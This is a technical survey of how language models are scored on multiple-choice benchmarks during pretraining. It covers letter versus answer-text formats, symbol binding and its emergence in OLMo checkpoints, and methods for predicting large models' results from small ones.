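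In the answer-text format, a model with no relevant knowledge can score above or below 25% because of the length and wording of the options. Testing the same models with the questions removed would give a better baseline than 25%, and some of the 12-point lead over chance on MMLU in this format might come from such clues. The steady rise during training is harder to explain this way, but models also get better at judging wording as they train.

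Madaan and colleagues recommend the answer-text format for comparing training choices early on, and argue that it still predicts results in the usual letter format. Across 70 models, accuracies in the two formats correlated at 0.92. But those models ranged from very weak to very strong, and almost any two tests of knowledge would correlate well over such a range. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a one-point advantage for one dataset in the answer-text format would later appear in the letter format. In a separate training run of a 13-billion-parameter model, the letter-format score stayed at chance well past 210 billion tokens and then jumped.

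Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, used the signal-to-noise ratio to choose benchmarks in nine languages that would be informative for models with 1.46 billion parameters. They trained four models with different seeds and generally required a ratio of at least 20. They also required the best model's lead over chance to be at least three times the spread between seeds. The two measures can rank benchmarks in opposite orders. In Hindi, a version of MMLU had a signal-to-noise ratio of 98 and HellaSwag had 47, but MMLU's lead over chance was 9 times the spread and HellaSwag's was 16 times. All of these figures are based on accuracy in the answer-text format.

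Using the best model makes the second requirement easier to meet by luck. The best of ten equally good runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. On MMLU by letter, that would raise the accuracy figure from 1.8 to about 3.3, just enough to pass, even though the average model was barely above chance.

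## Training runs in which models learn to answer by letter

Madaan and colleagues stopped training their ten models at 210 billion tokens, when the models' MMLU scores by letter were barely above chance. In longer runs, a model's score can rise above chance quite suddenly, often mainly because the model has learned to connect an answer with its label. Until then, its knowledge may not affect the probabilities of the letters, in which case no metric calculated from those probabilities can reveal it. The letter log-probability can therefore also have flat stretches and jumps.

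### Two runs that leave chance late

Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU's validation questions. The model's answer-text accuracy gave a useful signal early in training. Its accuracy by letter stayed near 25% until about 400 billion tokens, then climbed past the answer-text score, which levelled off. The model had used about 1.7 × 10²² operations by that point (using the approximation C ≈ 6ND), nearly twice the compute of each of the ten runs, so those runs may have ended too early.

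The OLMo curve shows only accuracy. Madaan and colleagues also plotted a continuous score for a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the Llama 2 architecture. When the model answered MMLU questions by letter, accuracy and the probability of the correct answer both jumped at about 800 billion training tokens, or 6.2 × 10²² operations. The larger model changed later, so size alone doesn't determine the timing. Each study followed a single run, and a run with another seed might have changed at a different point.

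Neither study plotted the letter log-probability, but the probability curve limits what it could have done. The average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average, so

mean letter log-probability ≤ ln(mean probability of the correct letter)

While the mean probability is 0.25, the right-hand side is −1.386, the score of an even guess. The limit also holds if the study used the option-restricted probability, because a letter's probability over the whole vocabulary can't exceed its share of the options' total probability.

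So before its jump, the 13-billion-parameter model could raise its letter log-probability towards −1.386 by putting more probability on the letters or by becoming less overconfident. It could not get meaningfully past that value until its mean probability rose as well. A plot of the whole run might therefore show a large early rise, as the model learns to answer with a letter, and a later rise of at most 1.39 nats, as it starts to favour correct letters. A developer could easily overlook the second, more important rise on a plot scaled to fit both.

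### The two formats change places

Strong models score much higher when they answer by letter than by answer text. Madaan and colleagues measured 78.7% on MMLU by letter for Llama 3 70B, against 60.6% by answer text. On ARC Challenge, Gu and colleagues measured 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by answer text for the same model, so it made almost five times as many errors by answer text. Weak models do better by answer text. Of the 15 models Gu and colleagues compared, the eight weakest were near chance on ARC Challenge by letter but above chance by answer text.

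One likely reason is that the letter format lets a strong model compare the options side by side. An answer-text score also depends on how natural each option's wording is, which still causes errors after the model has learned the subject. On HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a text, letter scores caught up with answer-text scores but did not pass them.

Gu and colleagues' standard tests each model in both formats and keeps the higher accuracy. This is a sensible way to compare finished models, but a learning curve made this way switches measures partway through. A team can't do the same with log-probabilities, because those for a single letter and those for a sentence are on different scales.

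The choice of format also affects how large an improvement looks. The Allen Institute announced that OLMo-7B-0424 (also called OLMo 1.7-7B) improved on the original OLMo-7B by 24 points on MMLU. In Gu and colleagues' results, the gap is only 13.9 points, 54.4% to 40.5%. The newer model's score there comes from answering by letter, while the older model scored higher when evaluated on the answer text. Part of the 24 points therefore probably reflects a better grasp of the format.

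### Learning to connect an answer with its label

To answer the question about Earth's core by letter, a model has to work out that the answer is iron and then produce B, the letter next to iron in the list. The second skill, which Joshua Robinson and David Wingate named symbol binding, isn't required in the answer-text format.

A simple calculation shows how late binding can produce a jump. Let k be the share of questions on which the model would pick the right option by content. Let b be the share of the time that its letter matches the option it picked, and suppose that otherwise it guesses evenly among the four letters. Then

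accuracy by letter = b × k + (1 − b) × 0.25

The next table uses invented values.

| Checkpoint | Right option by content (k) | Letter matches the choice (b) | Accuracy by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 42% | 90% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 45% | 100% | 45.0% |

Knowledge grows by a few points at each checkpoint, but most of the rise in the letter score comes at checkpoint 4. At the first two checkpoints, the letter probabilities don't depend on which option is right, so their logarithms can't show the growth in knowledge. If a real model binds letters to options weakly before it does so reliably, the log-probability could reveal the weak binding earlier than accuracy does, especially when a shared bias towards one letter keeps accuracy flat.

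In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test called Colors that measures binding almost in isolation. The prompt supplies the answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and then lists yellow and three other colours with labels. The model only has to give the label of a colour it has just read. Each of the 105 test questions follows three solved examples. The researchers put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a preference for one letter can't raise the score. All the models in their main comparison could name the colour in words every time, so their errors on the lettered version came from the format.

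The researchers then ran Colors on checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B, a later version of OLMo. Accuracy rose from near chance at 80,000 training steps to nearly 100% at 100,000, even though some of these checkpoints still did poorly on harder tests. If each step covered about 4 million tokens, the usual amount for OLMo models of this size, the rise came between 320 and 400 billion tokens. The MMLU score of OLMo-7B-0424 began to rise close to that point, which is good circumstantial evidence that binding caused the MMLU rise. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would check this more directly.

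Colors also shows a benefit of continuous scores once accuracy is high. Before computing probabilities, a model gives each token a raw score called a logit. If one token's logit leads another's by d, the first token is eᵈ times as probable as the second. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter usually had the highest logit, but its lead was small. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the lead widened substantially with further training, until the model put most of its probability on that letter. The next table shows the effect of a larger lead when the right letter leads each of the other three by the same amount.

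| Lead in logits | Correct letter's share of option mass | Logarithm of that share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −1.04 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.34 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 100% |

Accuracy is perfect in every row, while the log-probability rises by almost all of the 1.39 nats between guessing and certainty. More confidence is a real improvement on Colors because the prompt contains the answer, but on a harder exam, a small lead for the chosen answer may just mean that the model is unsure. The final Olmo checkpoint matched labels to answers almost perfectly on Colors, yet its leads stayed small on tests that were hard for it, even on questions it got right.

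### Where the letter comes from inside a model

To find out how models produce the letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state and checks whether its answer changes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a question on which A is correct and it answers A.
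2. Move the correct option to B, check that the model now answers B, and save the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the hidden state at that layer with the saved one.
4. See whether the answer changes from A to B, and repeat for every other layer.

If the answer changes, the saved state contains information that determines the letter. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 0724 7B, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive. Replacing the state at earlier layers mostly left the answer unchanged. Layer 24 also mattered most on HellaSwag, a much harder test, so the model seems to use the same process for easy and hard questions.

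Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on one token at a time. A single attention head accounted for most of the effect at layer 24. In later layers, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on the answer letters. The MLPs raised the logits of all the answer letters by about the same amount, while the attention heads widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others. This roughly matches the two parts of the letter log-probability, since MLPs help raise the option mass and attention heads determine how it is divided among the letters.

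With three solved examples in the prompt, the chosen letter got almost all the probability across the vocabulary. Without examples it got much less, although accuracy was similar. A team that changes the number of examples during a run could therefore see the letter log-probability jump even though the model hasn't changed.

Matching answers to labels is easier when the labels are familiar. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first gave probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. The model switched to the correct labels only at layer 29. A score with one set of labels may therefore not carry over to another.

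Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked at earlier points in the prompt and found that choosing an option and finding its label happen at different times. They studied two chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 2,365 questions from ARC Easy and a version of Colors in which "this object" replaces the object's name. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the model's answer from its hidden state. Some probes used the state just after the last option, and others used the states at the tokens "Answer: (" at the end of the prompt.

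The researchers then shuffled the letter labels but kept the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. At the end of the prompt, they could identify the letter but no longer the position. This suggests that the models pick an option by its content soon after reading the list and attach the letter just before answering.

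The patching results support the second stage better than the first. When Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that the probes used, the answer changed strongly only when they did so at the last token before the letter. The same replacement just after the list had almost no effect, so the model may not use the early information in that form, although it is present. The stages may also overlap. The researchers also copied a signal for "this option is correct" between two versions of a prompt with different labels. In Llama, copying it to the option with the same letter restored 87% of the original preference for the answer, while copying it to the option with the same content restored none. The label therefore already mattered before the model had processed the whole prompt.

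If models learn to choose an answer by its content before they learn to attach its letter, early checkpoints would do well when scored by answer text but perform at chance when scored by letter, as OLMo-7B-0424 did. But both studies used patching only on finished models, so those results don't show what changes inside a model as it learns to attach letters. Applying the probes to checkpoints from just before and after the jump on Colors would test this.

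### A grammar experiment that intervened during training

An experiment on a different skill provides stronger evidence about cause. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with three different seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the fall, some attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model should score the grammatical sentence in each pair higher than the ungrammatical one. For example, it should score "These patients do respect themselves" higher than "These patients do respect himself".

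The researchers checked whether thresholds in their metrics had caused these jumps. They replaced accuracy on BLiMP with the correct sentence's share of the pair's total probability, which is the option-restricted probability for two options. For the attention heads, they replaced a count of correct links with the amount of attention on the right word. Both continuous scores still changed abruptly.

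The share for BLiMP is a weaker check than the loss, because it can behave much like accuracy. In an example from the paper, the two sentences have average scores of −0.8 and −6.0. If these were the log-probabilities used for the share, the correct sentence's share would be 0.994, so a moderate shift in the scores could take the share from near 0 to near 1. The loss is an average negative log-probability over missing words, with no threshold, and it fell steeply in the same period.

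Chen and colleagues then added a penalty during training that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. The sudden improvement in grammar no longer appeared, which shows that the attention pattern, or something closely tied to it, was necessary for the improvement. Symbol binding could be tested similarly by suppressing the relevant attention heads during training and checking whether accuracy on MMLU by letter stayed at chance. One caution about the BERT result is that work cited in the paper suggests poor training settings can make learning look more abrupt than it needs to be.

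### Fine-tuning on the format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how teaching models the multiple-choice format changed their scores. They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters that had not gone through chat training. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones with the same training compute. The researchers suspected that the newer models had seen more material resembling the test, so they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens). Afterward, the difference between newer and older models was small and not statistically significant.

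For the older models, they also estimated how much compute a model needs before it leaves chance:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c)

Here C is the training compute, c is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise, and α sets how fast they rise after that. Without fine-tuning, the rise began at about 10²² operations, roughly the training compute of Pythia-6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, it began at about 6 × 10²⁰, 17 times less and roughly the training compute of Pythia-410M. A straight line fitted to accuracy against log compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after it. Fine-tuning therefore lowered the threshold enough that most of the curve looked smooth, but these results do not show that it removed the threshold.

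Several results suggest that fine-tuning helped more by teaching the models the format than by teaching them facts, though it could have done both. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU by answer text, newer and older models with the same compute did about equally well without any fine-tuning. They also found no significant gap on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag when scoring by answer text. A large gap appeared when they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, and it disappeared after fine-tuning. If the newer models had known more or had memorised test questions, they should have been ahead by answer text too.

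Accuracy on answer text gave smoother curves than a continuous score on letters. When models answered MMLU by letter, even the Brier score improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ operations. The researchers saw similar patterns on ARC and HellaSwag with lettered options.

These findings help explain why models rise above chance at different points in training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list OLMo 1.7, the OLMo-7B-0424 model that learned the format at around 400 billion tokens, among the models whose main training included instruction data, meaning examples of requests and good replies. The makers of StableLM 2 had also rewritten some of its training text to look more like question answering. In Gu and colleagues' tests, StableLM 2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better on MMLU by letter than by answer text. Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, each more than four times as large, did not. A team therefore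 can't assume that its model will learn the format at 400 billion tokens, or at any other fixed amount.

A developer could use the same method during training by giving a copy of each checkpoint the same short course of practice questions and then measuring the letter log-probability. This takes extra computing time at every checkpoint, and it measures what the model can do after practice rather than before. The method may also not remove every plateau. Du and colleagues saw early progress on RACE, which suggests that both MMLU's difficulty and its format contribute to the delay.

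### When newer models acquire the format

More recent training runs show that models don't learn multiple choice all at once as a single skill. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They asked for each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format. The four-option questions used numbers as labels instead of letters.

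They counted a fact as known if the model's average probability for the correct answer was at least 0.6, after rescaling so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1. With four options, that means a probability of at least 0.70 before rescaling. They counted a format as learned once the model knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

| Format | Training step at which the model met the criterion |
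|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Choosing among four options | 99,000 |
| Choosing which of two options is wrong | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | end of the final, long-context stage |

The checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, so the first three dates in the table are neighbouring checkpoints. The model met the criterion on four-option questions about two checkpoints after sentence completion, roughly 7% of the way through the main stage of training. It didn't meet the criterion for choosing the wrong option until about 62%, although the facts were the same. The criterion requires a high probability, so the model's accuracy may have risen earlier in some formats, and the dates don't show whether the rise was sudden.

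Learning to answer by letter did not let the model answer correctly about every fact it knew. Of 148 facts that it already knew in some other format, it got 72.3% right in four-option questions by the time Elhelo and colleagues expected, and the rest later or not at all. Facts that it first got right by choosing among options transferred less often. It got only 3% to 42% of them right on time in other formats, excluding true-or-false statements, depending on the pair of formats. A good letter score can therefore overstate how well a model could state the same facts without options to choose from.

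The study also used log-probabilities to measure how much of the variation in scores came from the format and how much from the fact. At about 14,000 steps, the format accounted for 84% and the fact for 3%. At the end of the main stage, the figures were 60% and 10%, and in the final chat model they were 3% and 35%. Most of the rest came from differences between wordings and from facts that were easier in one format than another. The 84% figure may be too high because the researchers subtracted the chance level and added 10⁻⁷ before taking logarithms. An answer exactly at chance therefore counts as −16.1, which makes formats near chance look extremely poor. Even so, an early log-probability in a single format seems to depend heavily on whether the model can handle that format.

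Some recent models still finish their main training without learning to answer by letter. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes Cloe, a model whose weights take only three values. On MMLU, it answered A to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions and scored 22.97%, close to the share of questions on which A is correct. After fine-tuning, it still chose A 48% of the time. The researchers stopped using letters and instead scored the text of each answer, normalised for length.

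In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added synthetic examples to their models' fine-tuning data to elicit multiple-choice answers from what the models already knew. A model that hasn't learned the format might reply in prose or, like Cloe, pick A almost every time. Both failures lower the letter log-probability, but a developer can distinguish them by checking the option mass, which is low when the model replies in prose. A model that always picks A can have a high option mass, but each letter's share of it barely changes from question to question.

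## Small experiments used to predict larger models

A team choosing its training data needs to know whether a small model's score predicts which choice will produce the best large model. A score can rise smoothly during training and still rank the wrong dataset highest. Several groups have tested scores by also training the large models and comparing the results with the predictions. Most of them score the text of the answer, because small models are usually at chance when they answer by letter.

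### Twenty-five datasets, fourteen sizes

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and 3 random seeds. The datasets were well-known collections of web text and versions of them that the researchers had filtered or mixed differently. The models had 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and full training used about 100 tokens per parameter. For the largest size, that came to 100 billion tokens and 7 × 10²⁰ operations.

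The aim was to predict which datasets give the best 1-billion-parameter models. The researchers judged this by accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests in the answer-text format, averaged over the three seeds. They measured success as decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of datasets that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones / all pairs

With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right. Decision accuracy is a rescaled version of Kendall's correlation, so 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.6.

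Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. Each of these models needs about 2% of the compute of a large one. Partly trained models predicted as well as smaller, fully trained models that used the same compute.

No method could be expected to reach 100%, because the large models' scores also vary with the random seed. For some datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was up to 2 points on most tests. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two datasets still has a standard error of about 1.6 points after averaging three runs, so the "correct" order of two similar datasets is partly random.

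The benchmarks differed greatly in how much compute was needed for useful predictions. On ARC Easy, accuracy gave consistently good predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while HellaSwag required far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy predicted little until the researchers used partly trained copies of the large models.

### Which scores picked the right dataset

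Magnusson and colleagues then tried other scores for the small models, but still used them to predict the large models' accuracy. The next table shows these scores for the question about Earth's core, using invented probabilities for the text of each answer. The first model gives 0.020 to "iron", 0.015 to "magma", 0.010 to "basalt" and 0.005 to "quartz". The second, trained on different data, gives 0.030, 0.040, 0.020 and 0.010, in the same order. The better result is in bold.

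| Score | Definition | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | probability of the correct text | 0.020 | **0.030** |
| Total probability | sum over all the options (the option mass) | 0.050 | **0.100** |
| Normalised correct probability | correct probability / total probability | **0.40** | 0.30 |
| Margin | correct probability − highest wrong probability | **0.005** | −0.010 |
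| Accuracy | 1 if the correct text has the highest probability | **1** | 0 |

The study averages plain probabilities over questions, which can rank models differently from an average of log-probabilities, as in the earlier ten-question example.

The main comparison also corrects for the number of characters in an answer. The printed formula divides the probability by that number, whereas the usual correction divides the log-probability. Taken literally, it hardly corrects for length. In the earlier example about Earth's mantle, the short wrong answer would still score about 500 times higher than the long right one. The choice of correction may not matter much here, since Magnusson and colleagues saw similar trends under every length correction they tried.

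At most small scales, correct probability and total probability predicted the best datasets at least as well as any other score. On five of the ten tests, they were clearly better than accuracy. With such continuous scores, decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag exceeded 80% using 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens.

Total probability predicts well even though it doesn't depend on which option is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text about the test's subject was in the model's training data, since plausible wrong answers come from the same subject as the right one. So a very small model's score may predict well because its training data resembles the test, even if the model can't pick out the right answers. The score is useful for choosing data, but it isn't evidence that the small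 model has begun to answer the questions.

Once the small models were within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy tended to overtake correct and total probability in decision accuracy. So did the margin and the normalised correct probability, the two continuous scores that penalise probability on wrong options. The decision accuracy of correct and total probability sometimes fell as compute grew. Some overtaking was inevitable, because as the small model approaches the size of the large one, its accuracy becomes nearly the same measurement as the target, while its correct probability remains a different one. Teams whose trial models are close in scale to the final model therefore have a reason to rank by accuracy or by a score that includes the wrong options.

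Changing the score helped most on programming. The small models' pass rates on the code tests HumanEval and MBPP predicted almost nothing, because the models solved too few problems. Scoring the small models by the probability they assigned to a reference solution raised decision accuracy to about 80%, with the large models still measured by pass rate.

The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and Minerva MATH, where decision accuracy stayed near chance. It exceeded 80% only when the researchers also compared the large models by correct probability instead of accuracy. The small models' results could predict which large models would assign higher probability to the correct solutions, but not which would solve more problems. The large models may have solved too few problems for their ranking by accuracy to be reliable.

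### Signal and noise in bits per byte

Heineman and colleagues used the same 25 datasets to study what makes a test good for such decisions. Their signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score of all the models. Their noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores:

signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] / [standard deviation over last checkpoints / mean of those checkpoints]

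In one comparison, the spread between models was 5.4% of the mean on MMLU and 5.6% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The noise was 0.4% and 1% respectively, so the spread was about 13.5 times the noise on MMLU and 5.6 times the noise on CommonsenseQA.

This ratio avoids the main problem with the one Madaan and colleagues used, which can be high for a score that stays at chance level. Here the two means are nearly equal and cancel out, leaving the range of scores divided by the noise. But the range also includes luck. If 25 equally good models differed only by noise of this size, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would still be about 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio near 4 is weak evidence that a test separates good datasets from bad ones.

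Measuring noise from neighbouring checkpoints takes much less compute than repeating training runs. To check that this method works, Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with the data in different orders. Across tests, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting parameters and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between tests, while signal or noise alone explained little.

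The researchers then compared each test's ordinary score with the bits per byte of the correct answer's text. Each cell in the next table gives the result for the ordinary score first, then for bits per byte. Decision accuracy is for using models with 150 million parameters to predict results for models with 1 billion. Forecast error is the relative error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's results from models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

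| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 2.1% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7% → 65.7% | 3.6% → 5.9% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 → 64.8 | 47.7% → 62.3% | 5.1% → 6.6% |
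| Jeopardy | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0% → 83.0% | 3.5% → 18.6% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |

The first six tests are multiple choice. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks. Jeopardy (quiz questions), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and GSM8K need written answers. Bits per byte gave better decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 tests and lower forecast error on 73%.

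However, these results only cover predicting a score in large models from the same score in small ones. The formula for decision accuracy uses the same score for both model sizes, and the detailed forecast results list errors in predicting bits per byte separately from errors in predicting the ordinary score. The 95.0% for ARC Challenge therefore means that a dataset that gives a small model better bits per byte usually does the same for a large model. It doesn't show that the dataset will give the large model higher accuracy.

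On GSM8K, small models predicted large models' likelihoods much better than their accuracy. Bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in large ones for 76.7% of pairs. Using the same collection of models, Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability of the correct solution was almost useless for predicting which models would solve more GSM8K problems. Their multiple-choice results are better evidence for using answer likelihoods, because they tested predictions of accuracy.

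The exceptions in the table also show that a high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee good predictions. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio increased almost eightfold, but both predictions got worse. BoolQ had one of the highest ratios of any test under bits per byte, but its decision accuracy was only 62.3%. Every BoolQ answer is "yes" or "no", so its score is more like a letter log-probability than the other tests' scores are. A model can improve on it by learning to answer with one of those words, or by matching how often each is correct. Datasets could differ widely and consistently in how well they teach these habits, which would produce a high ratio without showing which dataset teaches a model to answer the questions. The study didn't test this explanation.

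Heineman and colleagues also found two ways to reduce noise without a new metric. With bits per byte, averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points. They suspected that the subjects with low ratios have poorer questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is only weak support.

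### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Ranking datasets requires only the order of the results, but a developer may also want to forecast a model's accuracy before paying to train it. The usual method predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from the size of the training run, then converts that log-probability into accuracy.

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models used this method to forecast accuracy on ARC Challenge. According to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Meta first related training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, normalised by its length in characters, then used an S-shaped curve to relate this loss to accuracy. Meta also had to find the best balance between model size and data for each compute budget, which required many extra small models.

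Bhagia and colleagues simplified the procedure and tried it on eight tests. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used these to predict the performance of two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Together, the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

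The first step predicts L, the bits per byte of the correct answer's text, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as it sees more data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second step is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

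Since a is negative, accuracy rises as L falls. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets the curve's steepness. The researchers fitted the first equation to the small models at the end of training. For the second, they also used about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training, because models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

For MMLU, the fitted equations are

L = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45

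accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

The forecast for the smaller OLMo 2 model, with 6.89 billion parameters (excluding embeddings) and 3.95 trillion tokens, goes as follows:

1. The parameter term is 38.07 / 183.1 = 0.208.
2. The data term is 100.09 / 1,055 = 0.095.
3. Adding the 0.45 that remains gives L = 0.753 bits per byte.
4. The sigmoid converts this to an accuracy of 1.00 − 0.74 × 0.655 = 51.5%.

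The model's actual accuracy was about 49%. The researchers' own forecast missed by only 0.6 points, and rounding probably explains most of the difference. Changing the exponent from 0.23 to 0.235 would change the result by almost 2 points. Near this part of the curve, an improvement of 0.01 bits per byte raises accuracy by about 0.8 points.

The same equations predict that, with unlimited parameters and data, L would fall to 0.45 and accuracy would reach only about 77%. This limit applies to the answer-text format and this mixture of training data, and it is far outside the range of the small models.

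### Where the two steps go wrong

The method predicted accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within about 2 points for both models. Its predictions for ARC Challenge were 10 to 11 points too low. Bhagia and colleagues also tried two alternatives to bits per byte as the link between training and accuracy. One was the model's loss on C4, a collection of web text, and the other was a cross-entropy over all the answer options, including the wrong ones. The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

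| Test | Questions | Bits per byte of correct answer | Loss on web text | Cross-entropy over options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | **0.6** | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | **1.2** | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | **0.9** | 13.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | **1.0** | 4.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | **1.0** | 3.5 |
| Average of all eight tests | | 3.6 | **2.2** | 5.3 |

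The loss on web text, which involves no test questions, had the lowest average error for both target models. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer bits per byte because it did best on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. They also expect it to work better on subjects that ordinary web text covers poorly. Their results don't show that the log-probability of the correct answer is always the best measure to predict from, and a team could fit both with little extra work.

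The cross-entropy over options predicted accuracy slightly better in the second step, as expected, since accuracy also depends on the wrong options. But its values lie in such a narrow range that small errors in the first step become large errors in the forecast. On PIQA, which has two options, a cross-entropy of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy.

The range is narrow because the study calculates the score from the options' losses per byte, which differ very little. If the correct answer has a loss of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.90, the correct answer's share is only 52.5% and the cross-entropy is 0.644. A model with that lead on every question would still have 100% accuracy. In the letter format, a confident model's shares can approach 100%, so the poor result here isn't a reason to reject the option-restricted log-probability for letters.

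Errors in the two steps can also cancel out. On BoolQ, which Bhagia and colleagues left out of their eight main tests because it was noisy, the forecast of the loss was wrong by 11.4% and the sigmoid alone was wrong by 4.3%, but the complete forecast was within 1.8% of the true accuracy. On ARC Challenge, errors of 7.0% and 7.6% in the two steps produced a final error of 16.9%. An accurate final forecast for one model is therefore weak evidence that both steps work.

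Even fairly accurate forecasts may not help to choose a dataset. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting such curves to their small models, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. Their standard two-step version had an average error of 3.1 points, which can easily reverse the predicted order of two datasets that differ by only one point. Ranking models of one size, however, can't show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Such crossings were common in the data, though some may have been noise.

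### Forecasting each question separately

A single sigmoid treats a whole test as one object. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, the 2026 paper by Truong and colleagues, instead gives every question its own curve. It borrows item response theory, which designers of human exams use to estimate a person's ability from a few well-chosen questions. The basic formula is

expected probability of the correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

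Here θ is the model's ability, z is the difficulty of the question, and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If d is 1 and ability rises from −1 to 0 to 1, the expected probability rises from 27% to 50% to 73% on a question of difficulty 0, and from 5% to 12% to 27% on a question of difficulty 2. In the researchers' data, ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so two constants are enough to extend a model's curve to a larger scale.

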